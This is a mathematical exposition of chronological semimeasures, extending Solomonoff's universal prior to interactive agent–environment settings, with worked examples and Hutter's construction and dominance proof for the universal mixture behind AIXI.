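# Chronological semimeasures and universal priors over interactive environments

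## What changes when the data respond to the predictor?

A universal prior assigns probabilities to data before any data arrive, and is general enough to eventually predict well whichever computable process produces them. Ray Solomonoff published the first one in 1964 for sequence prediction, in which symbols arrive one at a time and the predictor gives a probability for every possible next symbol before seeing it. The predictions don't affect the symbols. The digits of π, for example, are the same whatever the predictor guesses. But what an agent sees next depends partly on what it has just done, and Solomonoff's prior does not cover that case as it stands. Its extension is a weighted mixture of *chronological semimeasures*, functions that give the probability of an agent's perceptions for any given sequence of its actions.

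### Solomonoff's prior for sequences

Fix a finite alphabet; 0 and 1 will do. A string is a finite run of symbols x = x_1 x_2 ... x_n, ε is the empty string, x_{<t} is the part of x before position t, and xa is x with one more symbol a on the end. A probability measure μ over infinite sequences comes down to a function on strings, where μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x. Two conditions make it a measure:

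μ(ε) = 1 and μ(x) = Σ_a μ(xa).

The probabilities of a string's one-symbol continuations sum to the probability of the string. For a fair coin, μ(x) = 2^(-n) for every string x of length n. The predicted probability that a follows x is μ(a | x) = μ(xa)/μ(x).

A Bayesian who does not know μ averages over the candidates, giving each some positive weight. The obvious candidates are the computable measures, whose values a program can calculate to any accuracy. There are only countably many programs, so the average exists. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) starts from this mixture and then explains the problem with it. No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, so there is no mechanical way to build a mixture over exactly that class. The theory therefore uses the lower semicomputable semimeasures, a somewhat larger class that a program can list.

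Theorists move beyond computable measures to get a universal one, not because computable measures are too narrow as hypotheses. *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* compares this move to a familiar step in computability theory, from sets whose membership a program can decide to sets whose members a program can list. There is a universal set among the listable sets but not among the decidable ones.

A *semimeasure* is a function ν on strings, never negative, with both equalities loosened:

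ν(ε) ≤ 1 and ν(x) ≥ Σ_a ν(xa).

A semimeasure ν may lose some probability at each symbol. The standard example is a program that prints x and then nothing more, because it has stopped or is stuck in a loop. The program contributes to ν(x) but not to the probability of any continuation of x.

A function ν is *lower semicomputable* if some program, given any x, outputs a non-decreasing sequence of fractions that converges to ν(x). Each fraction is a lower bound on ν(x), but we don't know how far below ν(x) it is. For a true measure, lower semicomputability implies computability, as Hutter (2005) points out in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*. The probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to one, so subtracting lower bounds on the others from one gives an upper bound on ν(x). The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures is larger than the class of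 computable measures only because its members' probabilities may sum to less than one.

The weights come from program length. Fix a universal computer, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and halts. (Self-delimiting means that no program is the opening stretch of another, which keeps the sum of 2^(-length) over all programs at or below one.) A million ones have a short program; a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the flips themselves. Leonid Levin showed that a program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures as ν_1, ν_2, ν_3 and so on, with repetitions, and K(ν) is then K of ν's position in the list. Solomonoff's prior becomes

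M(x) = Σ_ν 2^(-K(ν)) · ν(x).

Solomonoff himself used a different-looking definition, the probability that a universal machine prints something beginning with x when its program is chosen by coin flips. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor, and both give simple explanations the most weight while keeping every explanation that fits the data.

Since no term in the sum is negative, striking out all but one leaves

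M(x) ≥ c · 2^(-K(ν)) · ν(x)

for every string x and every ν in the class, where the constant c > 0 depends on the choice of universal machine and on nothing else. This is *dominance*. Logarithms make it more tangible. Suppose a predictor pays, for each symbol that occurs, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that symbol. M then pays in total at most K(ν) bits more than ν does, plus a constant, on any string whatever and however long. No assumption about where the string comes from enters here, which is why Sterkenburg also considers treating each ν as a rival prediction method instead of a hypothesis about nature.

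Any weighted sum over a countable class dominates the members of that class. According to Hutter (2005), the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures is distinctive because it also contains its weighted sum, M. The class of computable measures lacks this property, since he proves that no semimeasure computable to arbitrary accuracy dominates all computable measures.

From dominance Solomonoff derived, in 1978, the result that made the prior worth extending. Let a computable measure μ generate a binary sequence, and write E_μ for the average over sequences drawn from it. Then

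Σ_{t≥1} E_μ[ (M(0 | x_{<t}) − μ(0 | x_{<t}))² ] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1).

The left side is the total expected squared error over an infinite future. Because it is finite, the errors converge to zero with μ-probability one. If μ can be described in 100 bits, the bound is about 35, ignoring the machine-dependent constant, so the expected number of steps at which M's forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

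Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that, on a computable sequence, M's probability for the correct next symbol approaches one more slowly than any computable function, so we cannot tell when it will get close. Even so, M's total number of wrong guesses is at most about 1.4 for each bit of a program that generates the sequence.

### Taking turns with an environment

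Solomonoff's bound assumes that one fixed μ generates the string, and this assumption holds for many decisions. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls such settings passive and gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses, which has no effect on the weather. Medicine and chess are active because a wrong treatment may kill the patient and one blunder may lose the game. Minimizing an unknown function by trying out points is also active, even without a patient or an opponent, because the searcher learns the function's values only at the points chosen.

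The extension to active settings dates from 2000, when Hutter argued in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that game playing and optimisation do not reduce to sequence prediction, and set out to generalise the prior to cover them. In his model, an agent and an environment take turns. At step t the agent emits an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and usually a numerical reward. The sequence a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 ... is the history, and a policy is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next action from the history so far. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward might come from a human supervisor.

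Hutter models the agent and environment as two computers that share a pair of tapes, so that each one's output is the other's input. Each also has a private work tape. A symbol must be written on a shared tape before the other computer can read it, so the environment's output e_t can depend on the agent's actions a_1 through a_t but not on its later actions.

### The copy environment

One of the simplest environments in which the agent matters copies each action back as the percept. Actions and percepts are single bits, and e_t = a_t. The environment is deterministic, and there is hardly anything to learn about it. Yet the probability that the first percept is 1 depends on the agent: it is 1 if the agent starts with 1, 0 if it starts with 0, and 1/2 if it tosses a fair coin. The rest of the stream depends on the agent in the same way. An agent that always plays 1 sees 1111..., and one that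 alternates, starting with 1, sees 1010.... The percept stream has no distribution until the actions are given, so there is no μ to which Solomonoff's theorem could apply.

M can predict badly at every step if it is given only the percepts. Its probabilities for the two possible next bits sum to at most one, so at least one of the bits always has probability ½ or less. If an agent that can consult M plays that bit, and the environment returns it as the next percept, M incurs at least one full bit of logarithmic loss at every step, even though anyone who could see the actions would predict the percepts perfectly.

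The trick goes back to Hilary Putnam, who used a version of it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg gives a short version, which proves that no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. Solomonoff's bound avoids contradiction only because the bit sequence that defeats M is not computable. A predictor that only observes is unlikely to encounter such a sequence, but in the copy environment an agent can produce one through its own choices.

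The other option is to apply M to the entire history, actions included. For the copy environment, the string is then a_1 a_1 a_2 a_2 ..., which has an obvious regularity. But a distribution over histories describes one agent and one environment jointly, and an agent choosing an action needs the probability of each percept under every available action, including those it will reject. The agent that always plays 1, for example, has the history 1111... with probability one, so the true conditional probability of seeing 0 after playing 0 is zero divided by zero. The environment would return 0, but the joint distribution does not contain that information. M is positive on every string, so the corresponding ratio for M is defined. But Solomonoff's bound averages errors over histories drawn from the true distribution, so it does not limit the error after an action the agent never takes.

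Solomonoff's theorem also requires μ to be computable. The probability of a history is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its percepts, so an incomputable policy can make μ incomputable even when the environment is computable. If the agent in the copy environment reads its actions off an incomputable sequence, the history is incomputable too, although the environment is as simple as before. The measure that puts all its probability on that history then lies outside the class that M dominates. Such cases may well arise when an agent plans with an incomputable prior. M might still find the copying rule, but Solomonoff's theorem can't be used to show that it would.

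Hutter's remedy was to stop assigning probabilities to actions at all. They enter as conditions. For the copy environment,

ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t) = 1 if e_i = a_i for every i up to t, and 0 otherwise.

The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which the agent is free to choose. For each action string, the values sum to one over the percept strings. Over all pairs of an action string and a percept string of length three, they sum to eight, so ν is not a joint distribution, and Leike warns against reading it as one in a footnote to his definition. Because ν describes the copying rule without describing the agent, K(ν) is the same small number whether the agent alternates, tosses coins or follows no computable law.

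### What the extension was for

Hutter wanted the extended prior in order to define an agent. According to decision theory, an agent that knows its true environment should take the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it also makes the best choices later. Hutter replaced the unknown true environment with a universal mixture of environments, ξ, and named the resulting agent AIXI. Let r_i be the reward in percept e_i and m the last step that counts. At step t, AIXI takes the action a_t that attains the outermost maximum in max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + ... + r_m) · ξ(e_1...e_m || a_1...a_m), with past actions and percepts fixed at their actual values. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the intervening percepts. Taking each maximum requires comparing percept probabilities under different actions, which a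 prior over percepts alone cannot supply. AIXI is incomputable, and Hutter offered it in 2009 as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. He conceded in the same article that its convergence results "are much weaker than in the passive case".

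## What is a chronological semimeasure?

In the copy environment the actions settle every percept. Most environments leave something to chance, and some may stop answering altogether. A *chronological semimeasure* covers these cases as well. It is a function ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t), never negative, with

ν(ε || ε) ≤ 1 and Σ_{e_{t+1}} ν(e_1...e_{t+1} || a_1...a_{t+1}) ≤ ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t)

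for every history a_1 e_1 ... a_t e_t and every next action a_{t+1}. The second inequality is the one that Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, take as the defining condition. Its sum runs over the next percept alone, and it has to hold for each next action separately. So whatever the agent does next, the probabilities of the percepts that may follow add up to at most the value of the history so far. If both conditions hold with equality, as they do for the copy environment, ν is a chronological measure.

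### Two cycles of a faulty copier

Suppose the copier develops a fault. After action 0 it still returns 0 every time. After action 1 it returns 1 with probability 1/2, returns 0 with probability 1/4, and breaks with probability 1/4, after which it never returns anything again. Until it breaks, these probabilities are the same in every cycle.

The histories form a tree whose root, the empty history, has value 1. The root has two branches, one for each action, and the value stays at 1 along both because the environment assigns no probability to the agent's choice. Each action branch then splits by percept, and the value divides between the percepts. After action 0, percept 0 receives the full value of 1. After action 1, percept 1 receives 1/2, percept 0 receives 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is assigned to neither.

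The second cycle repeats the pattern from each of these histories. Take the one in which the agent played 1 and saw 1, with value 1/2. Both of its action branches start with 1/2. If the agent plays 0, all of that goes to percept 0. If it plays 1, then 1/4 goes to percept 1 and 1/8 to percept 0, and another 1/8 disappears. The sixteen histories of two cycles have these values:

| Actions | Percepts 00 | Percepts 01 | Percepts 10 | Percepts 11 | Sum |
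|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 9/16 |

Each row sums to the probability that the copier is still working after that row's two actions. The whole table sums to 49/16, which is greater than 1 and so can't be a probability.

This is why ν is not an ordinary semimeasure on histories. Under an ordinary semimeasure, the values of a string's one-symbol continuations sum to at most the value of the string. But appending an action to a history doesn't change its value under ν, so the values of the |A| possible continuations sum to |A| times the value of the history. The values of all histories of t cycles can sum to as much as |A|^t.

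A second description of environments, in Hutter's 2000 paper, makes the excess less odd. It starts with a probability distribution over deterministic environments, each of which is a complete rule for answering actions. Then ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t) is the probability of drawing a rule that answers a_1...a_t with e_1...e_t. For the faulty copier, we can imagine that chance fixes in advance what the machine would do in each cycle if the agent played 1. A rule under which the machine never breaks down contributes to all four rows of the table, so its probability enters the total four times. A rule that includes a breakdown contributes only to the rows whose actions it answers in full.

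As Wyeth and Hutter point out, the chronological condition is weaker than the ordinary semimeasure condition. The values of an ordinary semimeasure on histories cannot rise at either action or percept positions, so over a complete cycle they satisfy the chronological condition automatically. For example, if an agent tosses a fair coin for each action in the original copy environment, every history of t cycles in which the percepts match the actions has probability 2^(-t). Read as a chronological semimeasure, this function describes a copier that breaks down with probability 1/2 in every cycle, whatever the agent does. The condition alone therefore cannot distinguish an environment that may break down from a reliable one whose probabilities include the agent's coin tosses.

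### Looking ahead

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines the term in two steps. A *conditional semimeasure* takes an infinite sequence of actions and returns a semimeasure over percepts. It is *chronological* if it gives e_1...e_t the same probability under any two action sequences that agree on the first t actions. We can then drop the later actions from the notation.

The second step is needed because a conditional semimeasure may let a percept depend on an action the agent has not yet taken. Let all actions and percepts be bits, let the first percept equal the second action, e_1 = a_2, and let every later percept be 0. This is a valid distribution over percepts for each fixed action sequence, but it causes problems when an agent uses e_1 to choose a_2. If the agent always plays the opposite of e_1, no history is possible. If it always copies e_1, two different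 histories are possible after the same first action, each with probability 1.

The condition at the start of this section rules out this environment without referring to infinite sequences. If the second action is 0, the first percept must be 0, so the values ν(0e_2 || a_1 0) sum to 1 over e_2. By the condition, ν(0 || a_1) must then be at least 1. The same argument with second action 1 shows that ν(1 || a_1) must also be at least 1. Their sum is therefore at least 2, but the condition requires it to be at most ν(ε || ε), which is at most 1.

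A chronological semimeasure also differs from the conditional probability P(e_1...e_t | a_1...a_t), despite the similar notation. Computing the conditional probability requires a joint distribution over actions and percepts, and therefore a policy. Suppose the first percept is a fair coin toss, whatever the agent does, and the agent then sets a_2 equal to e_1. If we learn that a_2 = 1, we can infer that e_1 = 1, so P(e_1 = 1 | a_1, a_2 = 1) = 1. The environment's probability for e_1 = 1 is still 1/2, because forcing the agent to play 1 in the second cycle can't change the earlier toss.

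The difference is easy to locate if the joint distribution P comes from an environment and a policy, and all the conditional probabilities exist. The chain rule for ordinary conditioning reads

P(e_1...e_t | a_1...a_t) = Π_{i≤t} P(e_i | e_1...e_{i-1}, a_1...a_t),

in which every factor depends on all the actions, including those after cycle i. The chronological version stops at a_i:

ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t) = Π_{i≤t} P(e_i | e_1...e_{i-1}, a_1...a_i).

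Information theorists call the second product *causal conditioning*. It arose in their work on communication channels with feedback, where the sender sees the channel's earlier outputs before choosing the next input, just as an agent sees percepts before acting. James Massey studied such channels in his 1990 work on directed information, and Gerhard Kramer, in his 1998 doctoral thesis, wrote the causally conditioned probability of outputs given inputs with a double bar. With actions as inputs and percepts as outputs, his expression is the same as the one above.

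### One step at a time

We can recover the environment's behaviour in a single cycle by dividing:

ν(e_t | a_1 e_1 ... a_{t-1} e_{t-1} a_t) = ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t) / ν(e_1...e_{t-1} || a_1...a_{t-1}),

provided that the denominator is not zero. By the chronological condition these one-step probabilities sum to at most one over e_t. If we multiply them together from the first cycle to the last, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and what remains is ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t), assuming that ν(ε || ε) = 1. In the faulty copier, for example, the entry for actions 11 and percepts 10 is 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8.

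Conversely, suppose we assign non-negative numbers to the possible percepts after every history and next action, with each set of numbers summing to at most one. The products of these numbers along histories form a chronological semimeasure, because summing over e_t gives at most the product of the earlier factors. Many authors prefer to start from these factors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment as a map from a history and an action to a distribution over the next percept. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) begins with programs that generate whole histories, including actions, and gets the same product by setting the factors for the agent's actions to one.

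A policy is the mirror image of an environment. It gives probabilities to actions and takes the percepts as imposed:

π(a_1...a_t || e_1...e_{t-1}) = Π_{i≤t} π(a_i | a_1 e_1 ... a_{i-1} e_{i-1}).

In a policy π(a_1...a_t || e_1...e_{t-1}), the percept string is one symbol shorter than the action string because the agent moves first. The matching condition for a policy is that, for every percept e_t, the sum of π(a_1...a_{t+1} || e_1...e_t) over a_{t+1} is at most π(a_1...a_t || e_1...e_{t-1}). Wyeth and Hutter therefore use the term chronological semimeasure for both policies and environments.

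Neither of the two is a distribution over histories, but their product is:

ν^π(a_1 e_1 ... a_t e_t) = π(a_1...a_t || e_1...e_{t-1}) · ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t).

When the agent has acted but the environment has not yet returned a percept, the policy's factor π includes the new action and the environment's factor ν is unchanged. The condition on π ensures that the product, summed over possible actions, does not exceed its previous value. When the percept arrives, only ν changes, and its condition gives the same bound for the sum over percepts. The product therefore satisfies the requirement for an ordinary semimeasure at every position.

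Suppose an agent using the faulty copier chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin, and afterwards repeats the percept it has just seen. Only four two-cycle histories have positive probability. Written in the order action, percept, action, percept, they are 0000 with probability 1/2, 1000 and 1111 with probability 1/8 each, and 1110 with probability 1/16. These probabilities sum to 13/16. The missing 3/16 is the probability that the machine breaks down, with 1/8 from the first cycle and 1/16 from the second.

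If programs can approximate both π and ν from below, the product of their estimates also increases and converges to ν^π. Hence, as Wyeth and Hutter observe, a lower semicomputable policy and environment together produce a lower semicomputable semimeasure on histories. If the policy is incomputable, the semimeasure may not be lower semicomputable, even in the copy environment.

One policy is always available. Let the agent choose uniformly among its |A| actions in every cycle, regardless of the history. Then

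ν^π(a_1 e_1 ... a_t e_t) = |A|^(-t) · ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t).

At an action position, each of the |A| branches gets 1/|A| of the history's value, so the branches add up exactly to that value. At a percept position, the inequality is the chronological condition multiplied by a constant. Since |A|^(-t) is a computable fraction, multiplying estimates of ν from below by it gives estimates of ν^π from below. For the faulty copier, dividing every entry of the table by 4 reduces the total from 49/16 to 49/64, the chance that the machine survives two cycles of coin tossing.

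Every lower semicomputable environment comes from an ordinary lower semicomputable semimeasure on histories, and we can recover the environment by multiplying that semimeasure by |A|^t. To turn an arbitrary semimeasure on histories into an environment, we would have to divide by its action probabilities, and division may not preserve lower semicomputability.

### Two effective classes

The definition of a chronological semimeasure does not limit how hard ν is to compute. A universal mixture needs a class whose members a program can list, so we also require that a program can approximate each environment from below. There are two natural places to put this requirement.

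Hutter placed the computability requirement on the cumulative values ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t). Leike and Hutter do the same, and call the members of the class "lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures", or LSCCCSs. Ortega places the requirement on the one-step probabilities, the probability of each possible next symbol given the history, because his theory conditions on them and intervenes in them directly. His hypotheses generate actions as well as observations, but the same choice arises for environments alone.

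If an environment's one-step probabilities are lower semicomputable, so are its cumulative values, since we can multiply the one-step estimates and the products rise with them. The converse fails, and Ortega notes that his class is strictly smaller than the class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. The reason is that a one-step probability is a quotient of two cumulative values. A better estimate of the numerator raises the quotient, but a better estimate of the denominator lowers it, so successive estimates of the one-step probability may go up and down.

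A small example shows that there is sometimes no way round this. Let q be a number between 1/2 and 1 that a program can approximate from below but cannot compute, such as 1/2 plus half the probability that a universal computer halts on a self-delimiting program chosen by coin flips. Consider an environment that ignores the actions, with

ν(0 || a_1) = q and ν(00 || a_1 a_2) = 1/2,

and with value 0 for every other non-empty percept string. Since 1/2 is less than q, the chronological condition holds, and all the cumulative values are lower semicomputable. After a first percept of 0, the one-step probability of a second 0 is 1/(2q). A program that approximated 1/(2q) from below would also supply upper bounds on q that come as close as we like. Together with the lower bounds that we already have, they would let us compute q, which is impossible. This environment therefore belongs to Hutter's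 class and not to the narrower one. (Solomonoff's M is in the same position among sequence predictors, since Leike and Hutter place its conditional probabilities outside the lower semicomputable functions.)

The example depends on lost probability, because there is a positive probability that the second percept never arrives. The two classes coincide for environments that always produce a percept. The cumulative values of these environments are computable, for the same reason as with measures on sequences, so the one-step probabilities are quotients of computable numbers. Where the denominator might be zero, a program can keep its estimate of the quotient at 0 until it has confirmed that the history has positive probability.

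The choice of class matters little to anyone who cares only about computable environments that never stop answering, because both classes contain all of them. Hutter's class also contains environments whose probability of answering in a single cycle cannot be approximated from below, and it is hard to think of a practical reason to want those. The larger class is technically convenient, however, because sums and products of its cumulative values can be approximated directly, without division.

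### Even online semimeasures

The same object appears under a different name in algorithmic information theory. *On-Line Probability, Complexity and Randomness* (Chernov, Shen and colleagues, 2008) studies processes in which only some events have probabilities, and for the rest we know only what could happen. *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits* (Bauwens, 2013) retells its example of a chess tournament in which a coin toss decides who starts each game. The record alternates between tosses and winners. It would be no surprise if the winner depended on who started, but it would be very odd if the coin depended on who had won the previous game. One can test the coin by betting on the tosses alone, without having a probability for the outcome of any game.

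For binary strings whose even positions carry the probabilities, Bauwens gives the following definition. An *even online semimeasure* is a function P from strings to numbers between 0 and 1 such that

P(x0) + P(x1) ≤ P(x) if the added bit falls on an even position,

P(x0) = P(x1) = P(x) if the added bit falls on an odd position.

With binary alphabets, the definitions of a chronological semimeasure and an even online semimeasure describe the same functions. Let the odd bits be actions and the even bits percepts. Given a chronological semimeasure ν, set P(a_1 e_1 ... a_t e_t) = ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t), and leave the value unchanged after a further action. The second line then holds by construction, and the first is the chronological condition. Conversely, take any even online semimeasure and keep only its values on complete cycles. For a history x and a next action a, the first line gives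 P(xa0) + P(xa1) ≤ P(xa), and the second gives P(xa) = P(x), so these values satisfy the chronological condition. Each value in the middle of a cycle repeats the one before it, so lower semicomputability carries over in both directions. An *odd* online semimeasure, with the two lines exchanged, is a policy.

Bauwens and Marchenko (2025) write in *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* that AIXI models its environment with online a priori probability. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) trace the use of online algorithmic probability in reinforcement learning to Hutter's books.

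In the online formulation, the *even complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs each even bit after receiving the odd bits before it. For a history of the copy environment, the even complexity is a small constant, however erratic the actions are, because the program only has to repeat its latest input. Bauwens and Marchenko prove that for every computable even semimeasure P there is a constant c such that the even complexity of any string x is at most log_2(1/P(x)) + c. So if a computable environment gives the percepts a high probability, a short program can reproduce them from the actions.

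The proof encodes the percepts as a single number. The encoding starts with the interval from 0 to 1. An action leaves the interval unchanged. Each percept divides the current interval into a part of length P(x0) for 0 and a part of length P(x1) for 1, with any lost probability left as a gap, and the part for the percept that occurred becomes the new interval. After the whole history, the remaining interval has length P(x), so it contains a binary fraction of about log_2(1/P(x)) digits, which is the program. To reproduce the percepts, a machine repeats the divisions using the actions it receives and, at each percept position, outputs the bit whose part contains the fraction. For the faulty copier with actions 11 and percepts 11, the final interval has length 1/4, so two binary digits are enough.

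## How is the universal mixture built, and why does it dominate every environment in its class?

A mixture over the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures needs a list of them that a program can produce. In 2000, Hutter built such a list by keeping every program and trimming its output so that each yields a chronological semimeasure. Trimming leaves the output of already valid programs unchanged. It is needed because no finite check can pick out the valid programs, since a function that has obeyed the chronological condition on every history checked so far may still break it on the next one.

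### Listing the environments

Here h denotes a history a_1 e_1 ... a_t e_t, ν(h) is short for ν(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t), and hae is h extended by one cycle with action a and percept e.

The construction starts with a list of programs that each take a history h and a stage number s = 1, 2, 3, ... and return a non-negative fraction. Hutter uses the primitive recursive functions, which a program can list and which always return an answer. Each program approximates the function whose value at h is the supremum of the program's outputs over all stages, and every lower semicomputable function is approximated this way by some program on the list.

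We first adjust the estimate at each stage s by taking the largest output up to that stage, so that the estimates never fall, and multiplying it by 1 − 1/s. Neither step changes the limit. We call the adjusted estimate f(h, s) and set f(h, 0) = 0.

Trimming works down the tree of histories from the root. For the empty history, the trimmed estimate g(ε, s) is f(ε, i) for the latest stage i ≤ s at which this number is at most 1. For longer histories,

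g(hae, s) = f(hae, i), where i is the latest stage up to s with Σ_{e'} f(hae', i) ≤ g(h, s).

A new set of estimates for the percepts after an action replaces the old set only if its total is at most the parent's current value. Otherwise the old set stays in place, and the new one is tested again whenever the parent's value rises. The stage 0 estimates always meet this condition, so g is always defined.

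Suppose the parent's value is 1 and the successive estimates for percepts 0 and 1 after some action begin (1/4, 1/4), (1/2, 3/8), (3/4, 1/2). The totals are 1/2, 7/8 and 5/4. The first two pairs pass. The third fails, and so does every later one, because the estimates never decrease and the parent's value can't exceed 1. The trimmed function therefore stays at (1/2, 3/8). Another program for the same invalid function might have stopped at different values, but this doesn't matter because trimming only has to make an invalid function valid.

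The sum runs over the percepts that may follow one action. Each other action has its own test against the same full value of h. For ordinary sequences, all the continuations of a string must share its value, and this is the only real difference between the two constructions. Trimming is standard in the passive theory, where *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) similarly builds a list of semimeasures, leaving any function that is already a semimeasure unchanged.

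At every stage, g is a computable chronological semimeasure. It never decreases as s grows, because a set of estimates that has passed the test still passes when the parent's value is higher. Its limit is therefore a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure.

Hutter's presentation has a small gap here. His formula picks the largest passing estimate for each percept separately, but his proof assumes that they all come from one stage. That is true only if the estimates never fall. If a program returned (3/4, 0) and then (0, 3/4), both sets would pass, and picking the largest value for each percept would give (3/4, 3/4), which sums to 3/2. Making the estimates increasing from the outset closes the gap. Hutter does this only later, when he shows that valid functions survive.

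Now suppose the program approximates a valid environment ν. We show that g converges to ν by induction on the length of the history. At the root, no estimate exceeds ν(ε) ≤ 1, so every stage passes. For a longer history hae, assume g(h, s) converges to ν(h), and take any stage i. Each estimate f(hae, i) is strictly below its limit ν(hae) unless that limit is zero, so the sum of the estimates over e is either zero or strictly less than Σ_e ν(hae). The chronological condition ensures that Σ_e ν(hae) is at most ν(h). At some later stage, g(h, s) is therefore at least the sum from stage i, and the estimates from stage i pass. Since this holds for every i, g(hae, s) converges to ν(hae).

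The factor 1 − 1/s is needed for the word "strictly". Without it, a program for the copy environment might output the correct value 1 for the matching percept immediately, while its estimates for the parent rose through 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on without ever reaching 1. The percept's estimate would then never pass, and the trimmed environment would never produce an answer. With the factor, the percept's estimate at stage i is at most 1 − 1/i, and the parent's estimate eventually exceeds that bound.

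Trimming every program gives a list ν_1, ν_2, ν_3, ... that contains exactly the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. Each environment occurs infinitely often because infinitely many programs approximate it, but this repetition is harmless.

### Adding them up

The mixture is

ξ(h) = Σ_i w_i · ν_i(h), with w_i = 2^(-K(i)).

As with M, K(ν) means K(i), where i is ν's position in the list. If an environment appears more than once, we can use the position with the smallest K. Other weights would also work, and Wyeth and Hutter require only that they be positive, be lower semicomputable and sum to at most one. They offer 1/(i(i+1)), which sums to one over all i.

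The chronological condition passes from the members of the list to their sum. For every history h and next action a,

Σ_e ξ(hae) = Σ_i w_i · Σ_e ν_i(hae) ≤ Σ_i w_i · ν_i(h) = ξ(h).

At the root, ξ(ε) ≤ Σ_i w_i ≤ 1.

The last step is to approximate ξ from below. A program can search for ever shorter programs that print i, even though it can't compute K(i). Each shorter program it finds lowers the upper bound on K(i) and so raises the lower bound on 2^(-K(i)). The approximation at stage s is the sum of the first s terms of the mixture, using the current estimate of each weight and the current trimmed estimate of each ν_i(h). These sums rise with s and converge to ξ(h).

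So ξ belongs to the class it averages over, and has its own positions in the list, just as M does among the semimeasures on sequences. Striking out every term but one leaves

ξ(h) ≥ w_ν · ν(h)

for every history h and every ν in the class. This is dominance, and the proof is no longer than that. All the work went into the list.

If K(ν) is 20 for the copy environment, then ξ assigns a probability of at least 2^(-20), about one in a million, to percepts that match the actions, however long the history is. Its total logarithmic loss on those percepts is therefore at most 20 bits. This bound holds for every action sequence, however erratic.

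For the same reason, the agent's policy π plays no part. Multiplying both sides by π(a_1...a_t || e_1...e_{t-1}) gives

ξ^π(h) ≥ w_ν · ν^π(h)

on whole histories, with the same constant for every policy, computable or not. M, by contrast, need not dominate the true distribution over histories if the policy is incomputable.

Like M, ξ is incomputable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for M with an adversarial sequence like Putnam's, and the same argument works for ξ if we fix the actions at 0.

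### Drawing an environment by coin flips

Hutter's paper of 2000 starts from a different definition and brings in the weighted sum as an equivalent. Take a universal machine U with a program tape and a second tape for the actions. It may not read a_{t+1} until it has printed e_t. Fill the program tape with coin flips, and let P_U(h) be the probability that U prints e_1...e_t when it receives the actions a_1...a_t. As a sum,

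P_U(h) = Σ_q 2^(-length(q)),

where q ranges over the bit strings that U has read from the program tape at the moment when it finishes printing e_1...e_t. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a later account of AIXI, keeps this way of weighting environments by program length.

After action 0, the machine that represents the faulty copier prints 0 without reading the program tape. After action 1, it reads a bit. If the bit is 0, the machine prints 1. If the bit is 1, it reads another bit, prints 0 if that bit is 0, and otherwise loops forever. For actions 11 and percepts 10, the tape must begin with 0 for the first cycle and 10 for the second, which has probability 1/8, matching the table of two-cycle histories.

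P_U is a chronological semimeasure because the tapes on which U outputs different percepts e after the next action are disjoint subsets of the tapes on which it has produced h. On some of those tapes U may output no next percept, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than the probability of h. We can approximate P_U from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(-length(q)) each time a program q finishes printing the right percepts.

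Dominance now comes from simulation. Suppose that some machine T of the same kind has P_T = ν. Since U is universal, there is a prefix p after which U behaves exactly like T on the rest of the tape. If we keep only the strings that begin with p, we get

P_U(h) ≥ Σ_{q'} 2^(-length(pq')) = 2^(-length(p)) · P_T(h) = 2^(-length(p)) · ν(h),

where q' ranges over the strings on which T prints the percepts of h.

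The argument assumes that every ν in the class has a machine T, with a prefix no longer than K(ν) plus a constant. Hutter states this in 2000 but does not prove it ("This will not be done here"). His shorter paper from the same year, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, says only that universality can be shown. For computable deterministic environments the assumption holds trivially, because T can compute the response to each action without reading the program tape. Bauwens and Kuznetsov need only this case for classifiers, with inputs as actions and labels as percepts. If a k-bit program computes the classifier, a sum over programs gives its labels a probability of at least 2^(-k), no matter how many inputs arrive.

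Chernov and colleagues supply the missing step for the whole class by proving that every lower semicomputable online semimeasure comes from an interactive machine with random bits. Their proof gives each history a region of the interval from 0 to 1, with length equal to the value the semimeasure assigns to that history. The interval encoding of percepts used the same idea for computable environments, where the boundaries could be fixed in advance. Here we have only rising estimates of the values, so the regions have to grow.

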